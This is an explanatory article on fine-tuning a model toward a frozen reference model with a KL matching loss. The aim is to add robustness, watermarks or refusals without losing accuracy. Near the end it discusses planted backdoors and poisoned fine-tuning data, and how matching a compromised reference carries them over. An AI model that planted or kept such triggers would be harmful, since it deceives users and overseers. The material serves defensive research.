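# Fine-tuning toward a frozen reference model: adding a security property while keeping a model useful

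## The problem and the basic method

A neural network computes its outputs from its inputs using a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train the network, a program shows it examples, scores its outputs with a *loss* (a number that is high when the outputs are bad) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *Fine-tuning* continues this process from weights that already work, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Developers use it to change the behaviour of a finished model, including to add a security property such as resistance to manipulated inputs, a hidden mark in the model's text or a firmer refusal of dangerous requests.

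A model's abilities all depend on the same weights, so a change made for one purpose tends to disturb the others. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities during new training *catastrophic forgetting*, or just *forgetting*. A common remedy is to keep an unchanged copy of the original model, called the *reference model*. One part of the training loss adds the security property to the model being trained, called the *modified model*, while a second part trains it to give the same outputs as the reference model on clean data. *Clean data* means ordinary inputs, neither attacked nor chosen to trigger the new behaviour, and *utility* means how well a model does its normal work on them.

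### What the property costs on its own

Suppose the owner's model is CLIP, a widely used image model from OpenAI. CLIP contains one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the input inside the model. Training on more than 400 million images with captions brought the embeddings of matching pairs close together. To sort photographs into categories, a user writes one phrase per category ("This is a photo of a dog"), and CLIP picks the phrase whose embedding is closest in direction to the image's. A formula called softmax turns the similarities between the image and the phrases into *output probabilities*, one per category, which add up to one. A language model also produces output probabilities, but over the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words).

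CLIP does very badly on *adversarial examples*, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that the model gets them wrong. The attacker computes how to change each pixel to raise the model's loss, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range. Over 14 image collections, CLIP's *clean accuracy* (the share of right answers on unaltered images) was 62.03%, and its *robust accuracy* (the same measure on attacked images) was 2.35%.

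The direct defense is to fine-tune on attacked images paired with their correct labels. When Xing and colleagues ran TeCoA, the standard version of this method, robust accuracy rose to 33.00% but clean accuracy fell to 51.35%, making the model worse for users who never face an attack. Clean accuracy dropped from 83.83% to 55.79% on photographs of food, but by only about five points on STL10, a collection of common objects and animals.

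A related method, PMG-AFT, adds a penalty for departing from the outputs of a frozen original CLIP. It applies this penalty to attacked images, whereas the general method described below uses clean ones. In the same comparison, PMG-AFT improved both clean accuracy, to 54.25%, and robust accuracy, to 34.87%, but it recovered only about a quarter of the lost clean accuracy. The gain is also not dependable, because *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods after training on a smaller image collection and found that PMG-AFT had lower clean accuracy, 37.42% against 43.08%.

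Language models can lose even more accuracy. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with short refusals. Harmful answers fell from 60.4% of test questions to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three sets of mathematics and science problems fell from 63.40% to 32.49%. The underlying model had scored 40.76% before it was trained to reason. Fine-tuning instead on a second dataset, with long reasoning before each refusal, left accuracy at 56.31% and harmful answers at 30.8%.

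Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give this "safety tax" a formal definition. Write J for a model's average score on harmless reasoning problems, θ₀ for the weights before safety training and θ for the weights after it. The tax is then

$$T(\theta;\theta_0) = \max\big(J(\theta_0) - J(\theta),\ 0\big).$$

If the score stays the same or improves, the tax is zero. The same subtraction works for any ability that can be tested.

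Some security properties reduce a model's usefulness much less than others. One is a *watermark*, a hidden statistical signal in a model's outputs that the holder of a secret key can detect. A *fingerprint*, by contrast, is a hidden behaviour, such as a fixed reply to an odd secret prompt, that lets an owner recognise a model from its answers. In a common watermark design for text, the generating program uses the key to select a set of tokens at each step and makes them slightly more likely. A detector then counts how often the text uses tokens from these sets. If an owner publishes a model's weights, anyone can delete separate watermarking code, so the watermark has to be built into the weights. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports that doing this raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, by about 0.9 to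 1.9. Scores on three benchmarks stayed within about two percentage points.

### The two-part objective

The general form of the remedy is a sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_{\text{property}}(\theta) + \lambda \cdot \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{clean}}}\Big[\, d\big(p_{\theta_0}(x),\ p_{\theta}(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights of the modified model and θ₀ for the fixed weights of the reference model. The terms p(x) are the two models' outputs on a clean input x, d measures how far apart those outputs are, and 𝔼 is an average over the clean data. The first term is the *property loss*, which imposes the security property. The average in the second term is the *matching loss*, and the *weight* λ sets how much it counts. When λ is zero, this is plain fine-tuning, and when λ is very large, the model barely changes. Values in between give compromises, and the best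 of these form the *trade-off frontier*, where any further gain in security reduces utility.

For output probabilities the usual choice of d is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*, which for two distributions P and Q is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

The KL divergence is zero only when P and Q are identical. Suppose the reference model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for fox, and the modified model gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The KL divergence from the first to the second is about 0.085. Both models still pick "cat", so accuracy hasn't changed, but the matching loss is already above zero, so it penalizes the shift before any answer changes. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.092. Because of this asymmetry, KL is not a true distance, though Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people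 in the field call it one anyway. *Total variation distance*, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, is symmetric and equals 0.20 here. Where a model's useful output is an embedding, d can be the ordinary geometric distance between the two embeddings.

The property loss depends on the security property being added. For robustness, it is the classification error on images altered by an attack. For refusals, it is low when the model gives a refusal high probability. *MarkTune* (2025), a method for watermarking published weights, rewards a strong watermark signal and adds a term that keeps the model close to a reference distribution. That reference can be human-written text or a stronger model from the same family, so it need not be the original model.

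How much the two terms conflict also depends on the property. Robustness concerns attacked inputs and the matching loss concerns clean ones, so a model could in principle do well on both. A watermark has to show up in ordinary text, so a model that matched the unmarked original perfectly would carry no watermark. *Watermarkability* (2026) calculates the smallest departure from the original that a watermark rule allows, measured in KL divergence. If the rule requires a set of tokens to have a minimum total probability, the smallest change is to scale up the probabilities inside the set and scale down those outside it, keeping the proportions within each group. If the original gives the set a probability of 50% and the rule requires 70%, the divergence for that token is about 0.08 nats. If the original already meets the requirement, the divergence is zero.

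### One training step

For the robustness job, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Before training starts, the developer loads the original weights twice. One copy becomes the reference model, and its weights never change again. The other becomes the modified model.
2. The training program draws a batch of clean images, say 256 of them, and runs both models on it. This batch needs no labels, since the reference model's outputs serve as the targets.
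3. It compares the two sets of outputs image by image and averages the differences. This is the matching loss.
4. It draws a second batch, this time with labels. For each image it searches for the small change that most misleads the modified model in its current state, then scores the model's answers on the altered images against the correct labels. This is the property loss.
5. It multiplies the matching loss by λ, adds the property loss, works out how each weight of the modified model affects the total, and updates those weights only.

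Steps 2 to 5 then repeat many thousands of times. At the first update the two models are identical, so the matching loss is at its minimum of zero. Its gradient is therefore also zero, and only the property loss changes the weights. The matching loss starts to affect the updates once the modified model has drifted from the reference.

The method requires memory for a second model and one extra run of that model per clean batch. A developer who uses a fixed set of clean inputs can avoid most of this overhead by recording the reference outputs in advance, because they never change. After training, the developer deletes the reference model, and the modified model is the same size and speed as the original.

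### What "frozen" means here

In much of machine learning, freezing means holding some layers of the network under training fixed while the rest learn. In reference matching a whole separate copy stays fixed, and every weight of the modified model is free to move. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, tested both approaches. In one experiment they took a network trained on the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and taught it to tell bird species apart. Their accuracies come out as follows:

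| Method | ImageNet (%) | Birds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the existing layers, train new ones on top | 68.8 | 63.9 |
| Fine-tune without matching | 50.7 | 73.1 |
| Fine-tune and match the original network's outputs | 60.6 | 72.5 |

Freezing layers kept the old ability exactly, but the network learned to recognize the birds much less well. Matching scored about half a point lower than plain fine-tuning on birds, but recovered roughly ten of the eighteen points that plain fine-tuning had lost on ImageNet. It needed no ImageNet pictures, because Li and Hoiem recorded the original network's output probabilities on the *bird* photographs and trained the network to keep reproducing them.

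Another alternative leaves all the weights free but penalises their distance from the original values, with a term proportional to ‖θ − θ₀‖². Li and Hoiem also tried this, and its results fell between those of freezing and plain fine-tuning. They preferred matching because many small changes in the weights can add up to a large change in the outputs, which are what a user sees. Partial freezing is still used in safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method, RPSA, that freezes only the parameters most critical for reasoning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) group earlier remedies for forgetting by whether they constrain the weights, the internal features or the outputs. Reference matching constrains the outputs, or the features when it compares embeddings taken from inside a model.

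### Where the idea came from

Training one network to reproduce another's outputs began as a way to make models smaller. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, called it distillation and credited Rich Caruana and collaborators with an earlier version. Hinton and colleagues argued that the probabilities a trained model gives to wrong answers carry information. For example, a model is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. The label "BMW" omits this information. In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146, but the small one made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities. Hinton and colleagues got their best results from a weighted average of two losses, one for matching the large network and one for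 matching the correct labels, which is close to the two-part objective above.

Li and Hoiem repurposed the distillation loss to preserve a network's old abilities while it learned new ones. They took the targets from an earlier version of the same network.

A second line of work came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a high reward instead of imitating examples. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, wanted a melody-writing network to follow rules of music theory without losing what it had learned from real melodies. They kept a fixed copy of the pretrained network and penalised KL divergence from it, partly because nobody could fully trust the hand-written rewards. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, carried the penalty over to language models. They fitted a reward r to human judgements of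 text, started the new model π as a copy of the pretrained model ρ, and trained it on

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)},$$

where x is the prompt, y the model's continuation and β plays the part of λ. Averaged over the model's own continuations, the second term is β times the KL divergence. Maximising one of their rewards without this constraint, they explain, would lead to incoherent text. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) writes the same recipe as a task loss plus α times a KL loss.

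According to Lambert, most implementations of training from human feedback included such a penalty by 2026. They usually compute it on text the modified model has just generated, whereas the training step above computes it on a separate clean batch.

Security researchers have used both the KL penalty and distillation. Wang and colleagues' PMG-AFT (2024) used the KL penalty when fine-tuning CLIP for robustness. Watermarking can use distillation more directly. *Mark Your LLM* (2025) describes one scheme in which the reference is a model whose outputs already carry a watermark, added by separate code as the text is generated. Training a model to match those outputs puts the watermark into its weights, so a single KL loss both adds the watermark and keeps the model close to the reference.

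## How matching a frozen model keeps accuracy

### The gradient of the matching loss

Training follows the *gradient* of the loss, a list of how fast the loss would rise if each number in the model rose slightly, and moves every number the opposite way. The effect of the matching loss is easiest to see in the model's *scores* (also called logits), the raw numbers that softmax turns into probabilities. Write z_k for the score of answer k, p_k for its probability under the modified model and q_k for its probability under the reference model. Softmax sets p_k = e^{z_k} / Σ_j e^{z_j}, so the KL divergence from the reference to the modified model is

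$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \log q_i \;-\; \sum_i q_i z_i \;+\; \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The first sum involves only the frozen model and never changes. Differentiating the other two terms with respect to z_k gives −q_k and p_k, and therefore

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k.$$

For the earlier photograph, the reference model gives 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for fox. If the property loss has moved the modified model to 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the gradient is (−0.15, +0.15, 0), so the matching loss raises the score for cat, lowers the score for dog and leaves fox alone. The correction to each score equals in size the drift in that answer's probability, so there is no correction at the first update.

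Training settles where λ times this correction cancels the push from the property loss. If the property does not depend on the model's outputs for ordinary cat photographs, drift in those outputs is a side effect, and even a modest λ can undo most of it. A watermark's property loss, by contrast, keeps pushing on the clean outputs.

Fine-tuning without side effects also requires spare capacity in the network. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on mostly English text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a KL penalty toward the original. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. One trained on 17,000 tokens per weight had almost no spare capacity, so every gain in Spanish made its English worse, and changing λ only shifted the balance between the two. Most of these models had at most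 46 million weights, but developers now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, and such models may have little capacity left for a security property.

### Why probabilities beat labels

Mixing ordinary labelled photographs into the training and scoring the model on the correct answers would be simpler, but it would change the modified model even while it is still identical to the reference. For the label "cat", the target probabilities are 1, 0 and 0, so the gradient at that point is (−0.30, +0.20, +0.10), and training keeps raising the score for cat until its probability reaches 1. The label also omits the probabilities of the wrong answers, which Hinton and colleagues argued carry information too. With a thousand categories, the reference model supplies 999 independent numbers per photograph instead of one category name. The drawback of matching is that it preserves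 the reference model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

Each token in a text can serve as a label, because it is the "correct" continuation of the text before it. If the reference model wrote the text, the tokens are random draws from q, and training on them gives the same gradient as the KL divergence *on average*, but single draws are noisy. When the two models still agree, drawing "cat" gives the gradient above and drawing "dog" gives (+0.70, −0.80, +0.10). Over many draws the gradients cancel, but a small batch leaves a remainder that changes the model even though it already matches the reference. The KL divergence avoids this noise by using all the probabilities at once.

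Marek and colleagues compared next-token training with a KL penalty that matches a frozen copy's probabilities. They taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and added a second loss on general text. That text came either from the model itself or from the training data of another model, OLMo 3. With either text, the KL penalty almost completely prevented drops in scores on three knowledge benchmarks. Next-token training on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than plain fine-tuning did. They suggest this is probably because next-token training makes the model learn unfamiliar text, while the KL penalty only trains it to keep its predictions. In a model of 205 million weights that they had trained from scratch, next-token training did only slightly worse than the KL penalty, so the advantage of matching full probabilities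 depends on the setting.

### How much drift it takes to change an answer

Users notice a drift in probabilities mostly when it changes an answer. For the photograph above, the KL divergence from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) is about 0.057 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the total variation distance is 0.15. The reference model puts cat ahead of dog by 0.50. Moving probability t from cat to dog shrinks this lead by 2t, the most that any change with total variation t can shrink it, so the top answer can change only once total variation reaches 0.25, half the lead.

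Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this into a condition on the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV}(q,p) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}.$$

A KL divergence below 2 × 0.25² = 0.125 therefore guarantees that the answer is still cat. This bound is slightly cautious, since the smallest KL divergence that produces a tie is 0.147, at (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). In general, if the reference model's top answer leads the next one by a probability of g, a KL divergence below g²/2 guarantees that the top answer stays the same.

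A modified model can exceed the limit and still give the same answer. If it assigns this photograph probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, its KL divergence from the reference is about 0.34, but it has only become more confident that the photograph shows a cat. Keeping the KL divergence low is therefore sufficient to protect accuracy, but not necessary.

The guarantee is also much weaker when the lead is small. At a lead of 0.02, the limit falls to 0.0002, which almost any fine-tuning will exceed. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, track a similar lead for individual facts. Their margin is the difference in log-probability between the right answer and its strongest rival, and they count a fact as forgotten when the margin falls below zero. They tried to bound each fact's risk of being forgotten using measurements made before the fine-tuning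 run. A simplified bound failed in 14 of 112 conditions, always on facts whose margin was no larger than the measured change during the run in how the fact responded to training updates.

Training minimises the *average* KL divergence, which can be low even when some inputs have a high divergence. Suppose the average is 0.01 nats over 1,000 clean photographs, or 10 nats in total. At most 80 photographs can then have a divergence of 0.125 or more. If the reference model's top answer leads by at least 0.50 on every photograph, an answer can change only at or above that divergence, so at least 920 answers stay the same. If the lead is only 0.10, the threshold falls to 0.005. All 1,000 photographs could exceed that, so the average guarantees nothing. The average also doesn't cover kinds of input that are missing from the clean data.

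Small divergences per token also add up over long texts. The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum over its tokens, so 0.01 nats per token becomes 5 nats over a 500-token answer written by the reference model. Pinsker's inequality then gives a bound above 1 on total variation, which rules nothing out because total variation never exceeds 1. The modified model may well still solve the same problems, but only testing can show that.

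### Choosing the distance

The two directions of KL divergence penalize different errors. Suppose the reference model gives three possible continuations of a sentence probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. One modified model gives the second continuation almost no probability, and another gives the third much more probability than the reference model does.

| Modified model | Probabilities | KL(reference‖modified) | KL(modified‖reference) |
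|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the second continuation | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Takes up the third | 0.35, 0.34, 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.82 |

The *forward* KL divergence, KL(reference‖modified), averages over the reference model's outputs, so it is large when the modified model has lost one of the reference's behaviours. The *reverse* KL divergence, KL(modified‖reference), averages over the modified model's outputs and, as Lambert explains, becomes large when the modified model puts substantial probability where the reference puts little.

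The gradients differ too. With reverse KL, the slope for score k is p_k(log(p_k/q_k) − KL(p‖q)). The factor p_k means that an answer gets almost no correction once the modified model gives it a very low probability. In the first row of the table, the slope for the lost continuation is −0.48 with forward KL and only about −0.05 with reverse KL. This favours forward KL for preserving everything the original model could do. Reverse KL is convenient in reinforcement learning, where the modified model is already generating text, and it suits a developer mainly worried about strange new output.

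Developers can also penalise the squared difference between the two models' scores. Adding the same number to every score counts as drift under this penalty, even though it leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The penalty also weights every score equally, so in a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, most of it may come from tokens that neither model would ever produce. However, its gradient keeps growing with the difference, whereas the gradient p_k − q_k never exceeds 1 in size.

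CLIP's users write their own category phrases, so matching its embeddings is often better than matching its probabilities. Matching probabilities over one list of phrases constrains the model only for that list. If an image embedding of length one moves by a distance of 0.1, its similarity to *any* phrase embedding of length one changes by at most 0.1, so matching embeddings constrains the model for every list. FARE, a method for making CLIP robust, relies on a bound of this kind.

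Matching hidden layers is stricter still, because many internal arrangements can produce the same outputs, and the new property may need one that differs from the original's. There is some evidence that a model's internals matter for forgetting. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, fine-tuned a model of 3 billion weights on science questions and identified which attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) it used for them. After supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on supplied answers, the model still used about 52% of the heads the original had used. A version that went on to reinforcement learning used about 68% and kept more of its earlier abilities, even though its outputs on the retention tests were further from the original's in KL divergence. The larger divergence may be partly because KL divergence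 also rises when a model becomes more confident in the same answers. The experiment covered one model and one task, and no model was trained to match hidden layers.

### Penalties on weight change

A penalty on weight change needs neither clean data nor a second model to run. It is also closely related to the matching loss. For a small change Δθ in the weights,

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta,$$

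where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how sensitive the outputs are to each weight and each pair of weights. The plain penalty ‖Δθ‖² replaces F with a constant, so a weight that affects every answer costs no more to move than one that affects none. Weighting the penalty by F repairs this, and Shenfeld and colleagues count elastic weight consolidation, a well-known method of that type, as an approximation to minimising KL divergence. But F has as many entries as the square of the number of weights, so developers have to simplify it drastically, and the formula fails for large changes anyway. The matching loss avoids both problems by measuring the outputs directly.

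A hard restriction on the weights can still work well. Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, rank the directions in each weight matrix by how strongly the matrix amplifies them, hold the top 99% fixed and train only the rest. In a deliberately easy test on a model with half a billion weights, both ordinary fine-tuning and the restricted version learned the new examples, but ordinary fine-tuning raised the loss on unrelated sentences by 13.0, compared with 0.13 for the restricted version. On Qwen3-8B, a larger language model from Alibaba, the method matched ordinary fine-tuning's accuracy on the new task while keeping far more of the earlier abilities. The restricted models also stayed two to four times closer to the original in KL divergence on general text.

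### Does drift predict forgetting?

The argument so far is that a model keeps its accuracy on a set of inputs if its outputs on them don't change. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al.) makes the stronger claim that how far a model's outputs drift on the *new task* predicts how much it forgets on all others.

The researchers first compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They taught Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, and taught a robot-control model to pick up a can. Reinforcement learning rewarded only success, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of versions with each method, using different settings, and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and earlier abilities. For the language models, they measured earlier abilities on six general benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no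 loss of earlier abilities. Supervised models that reached the same level on the new task lost much more, especially when that task was mathematics.

To find the cause, they built a toy version that they could run about 500 times per method. A small network learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, and then trained only on telling even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different outputs were perfectly accurate. Shenfeld and colleagues plotted the loss of accuracy on clothing against the forward KL divergence from the original, measured on the digits. Both training methods fell on the same curve, with an R² of 0.96, meaning that the curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models R² was 0.71. They also tried other measures in the toy task:

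| Measure of change in the toy task | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(original‖fine-tuned) | 0.96 |
| KL(fine-tuned‖original) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in hidden activations (squared) | 0.55 |
| Weight change (sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |

This correlation could arise just because longer or rougher training increases both quantities. The oracle-label test addresses that possibility. For each digit image, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels that were always correct and otherwise as close as possible to the original network's outputs. For an even digit, these labels kept the network's relative preferences among the even answers and removed the odd ones. Ordinary supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So reinforcement learning's advantage in the toy task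 came from where the model ended up, and a supervised method with well-chosen targets could do better. The calculation requires knowing every correct answer, which is possible for even and odd digits but not for essays or computer code. For language models, the evidence is still mainly correlational.

The link between drift and forgetting was much weaker in a second study. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. They too found that models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less and drifted less. But across all the models, methods and tasks for which they report drift, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. The square of that is 0.27, which is not strictly comparable with the earlier 0.71 because it comes from a straight line through mixed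 tasks rather than a fitted curve.

Their individual results are more informative than the average, because a larger KL divergence did not always come with a larger loss. A Qwen model trained on its own correct answers to knowledge questions had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points on other tasks, while a Llama model that learned arithmetic by reinforcement had a divergence of 70.6 and lost nothing. This also happened within a single task. When the smaller Llama model trained on knowledge questions, one run had a divergence of 39.3 and lost 34.6 points, and another had a divergence of 48.4 and lost 28.9. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from 100 examples, so some of this is probably noise, but noise would not easily explain a reversal as large as the one between 3.0 and 70.6. New-task KL divergence seems useful for comparing runs on the same task but unreliable as a general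 measure of damage.

Other results support this. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that higher KL divergence on the new task went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less forgetting on another, with six runs per comparison. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), the link between higher divergence and more forgetting held for models trained by evolution strategies, which try out random changes to the weights, but not for models trained by a standard form of reinforcement learning.

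Both main research groups attribute the good results of reinforcement learning to training on text that the model has just produced, not to a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues did not use a penalty, and Chen and colleagues found similar trade-offs with and without one, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. In a simulation with bell curves, Chen and colleagues gave a model separate "old" and "new" peaks. They found that minimising reverse KL to the desired result can move the new peak toward the task and leave the old one in place, while forward KL pulled probability away from the old peak. With a single peak the ranking reversed, and reverse KL also caused forgetting when the new task was far enough away. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves for a similar two-part model that the optimum under reverse KL keeps the old part's proper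 share of probability. These results concern the loss used to learn the new task, so they do not contradict the case for forward KL in the matching loss.

### From the new task to clean data

Both studies measured drift on the new task, whereas the matching loss measures it on clean data. This difference is large for a security property, because the "new task" consists of attacked images or harmful requests, where the developer wants the outputs to change. Suppose the original model complies with a harmful request 90% of the time, and the safeguarded model should comply 1% of the time. Counting only the choice between complying and refusing, the forward KL divergence is already about 3.8 nats. A penalty strong enough to prevent that drift would also stop the model from learning the safeguard.

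The finding from *RL's Razor* can still guide the design of the property loss. Among outputs that satisfy the property, the developer should train toward those closest to what the original model would have produced. For refusals, this suggests using the model's own style of wording and reasoning. The long-reasoning refusals of Huang and colleagues only partly fit this advice, because training on them preserved more accuracy than training on short refusals but left the model giving far more harmful answers.

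Experiments have given mixed results for applying the penalty to the new task's inputs. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, applied reverse KL this way while training Qwen models of four sizes on five writing tasks, with 1,000 examples each. Without a penalty, general benchmark scores fell by an average of 15.4 points. A moderate penalty cut the drop to 1.2 points but also reduced the gain on the new tasks from 2.5 points to 1.8. Chavan and colleagues tried a similar penalty while training Qwen3-8B on long reasoning examples, but weak versions did not prevent forgetting, and strong ones blocked learning without protecting the earlier abilities. The longer examples and heavier training may explain the difference, but neither study tested that.

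Applying the penalty to general text, as in the Verilog experiment, avoids much of this conflict because the model is free to change on the new task. The argument for the method also depends less on any empirical law of forgetting. If the clean data resemble what users will ask, low drift on those data protects the answers directly, subject to the limits on averages and close calls. Shenfeld and colleagues object that a general-purpose model has too many earlier tasks for anyone to measure drift on all of them. They are right, so the method protects only the kinds of tasks that the clean data cover.

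Matching a reference model can only preserve abilities that the reference model has. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) examines models that learn to solve problems during reinforcement learning and later forget how to solve some of them. The starting model could already solve most of the programming problems within 64 attempts. A stronger KL penalty preserved that ability but sharply limited further improvement. On mathematics, where the starting model had more to learn, the penalty held back progress, and the model still forgot more than it did when retrained on its own successful solutions.

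## Choosing the reference model and the clean data

The reference model and clean data define "utility" during training. Training toward a reference model that writes poor French will keep the fine-tuned model's French poor, and if the clean data contain no French, training won't protect the model's French from getting worse.

### Which model to match

Developers usually choose the original model as the reference. They already have it, and users already know it, so it is the natural standard for measuring lost utility.

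When training has several stages, a later checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through) can be a better reference than the original model. The original lacks any property that earlier stages added, so matching it on inputs that trigger the property would remove the property. Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, trained Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model that generates and edits images, in two stages so that it would fail to edit pictures that an artist had protected with a tool that adds an almost invisible pattern. The model's autoencoder is a pair of networks that compress a picture into a grid of numbers and rebuild it. In the first stage, they trained the autoencoder to turn protected pictures into a high-contrast design and to match a frozen copy of the original autoencoder on unprotected ones. In the second, they trained it to keep this behaviour even if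 an attacker fine-tunes the published weights to remove it. The main reference in the second stage was a frozen copy of the autoencoder from the first stage, which supplied targets for both protected and unprotected pictures.

The second stage made the protection last much longer. Kang and colleagues scored protection by how much an edit of a protected picture differed from an edit of the same picture without protection. The original model scored 0.225. After twenty passes of the attack, the model from the first stage scored 0.118 and the model from the second scored 0.622. But the reconstructions of ordinary pictures got worse. Their similarity to the original autoencoder's reconstructions fell from 30.9 to 25.7 decibels, so the typical pixel error grew from roughly 3% to 5% of the brightness range. Without the loss that preserved the checkpoint's behaviour, similarity fell to 9.2 decibels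 and the model could no longer reproduce ordinary pictures. That loss also rewarded accurate reconstruction of the pictures, so matching the checkpoint doesn't account for all of the benefit.

Using a later checkpoint as the reference also carries over any damage from the earlier stage. Even a perfect match to the protected autoencoder would have left similarity at 30.9 decibels. A developer could avoid this by matching the protected checkpoint on inputs that trigger the property and the original model on clean data, but this would require running a third model.

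Another option is to match a stronger model, as MarkTune allows, so that the modified model improves while it gains the property. The matching loss then starts above zero and changes the model even on inputs that the property does not affect. Even if the loss becomes low, so that the model resembles the stronger one, it may no longer give the answers its users relied on. It is also harder to compare token probabilities if the two models divide text into different tokens, and replacing CLIP's embeddings with another model's would break any software built on the old ones.

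### Faults copied from the reference

Matching preserves the reference model's mistakes, so it can undo improvements. Suppose the reference model gives a photograph of a fox a probability of 0.80 for dog and 0.20 for fox, and robustness training improves this to 0.60 and 0.40. The gradient of the matching loss is then (−0.20, +0.20), so a gradient descent step raises the score for dog and lowers the score for fox. Matching on job applications will likewise preserve a reference model's bias, such as rating otherwise identical applications differently depending on the applicant's name. A developer who has labels can drop the inputs that the reference model gets wrong, but biases are harder to find and remove this way.

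A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour, planted by an attacker, that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. If the original model has one, the modified model starts with it. Clean data without the trigger give the matching loss no direct information about the backdoor, so matching will not remove it. If the clean data do contain the trigger, for example because they came from the same poisoned source as the original training set, matching trains the model to keep the backdoor. A separate reference model with a backdoor could also pass it to a modified model that never had one. Developers should therefore check the reference for backdoors before training, although a check can miss a trigger that nobody thinks to try.

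The closest experiment on a compromised reference model concerns data filtering, not output matching. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for removing harmful examples from data that customers submit for fine-tuning. It uses a reference model, normally the model before fine-tuning, to estimate how much one training step on each example would weaken the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, then discards the worst examples. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, the fine-tuned model failed to refuse 98% of harmful test requests without filtering and 1% with it.

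Hu and colleagues then took reference models from different points in two training runs, one on harmless data only and one on a mixture of harmless and harmful data. They used each reference to filter the same mixed dataset, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on what remained. The final models scored close to 1 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5 when the reference came from the harmless run, but became highly harmful when it came from the mixed run. Every final model started from the same weights, so the harm must have come from the examples that references from the mixed run failed to remove. A likely reason is that a model that has already learned the harmful examples has little more to learn from them, so the method underestimates their effect.

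With output matching, a compromised reference model influences the fine-tuned model more directly, because its outputs are the training targets. But the fault may never appear on clean data that contain no harmful requests, so a developer cannot use the GradShield result to predict how much damage to expect.

### Which inputs to match on

Matching the reference model on one kind of input also gives some protection to similar inputs, but how far this extends is not guaranteed, and each common source of clean data leaves out different kinds of input.

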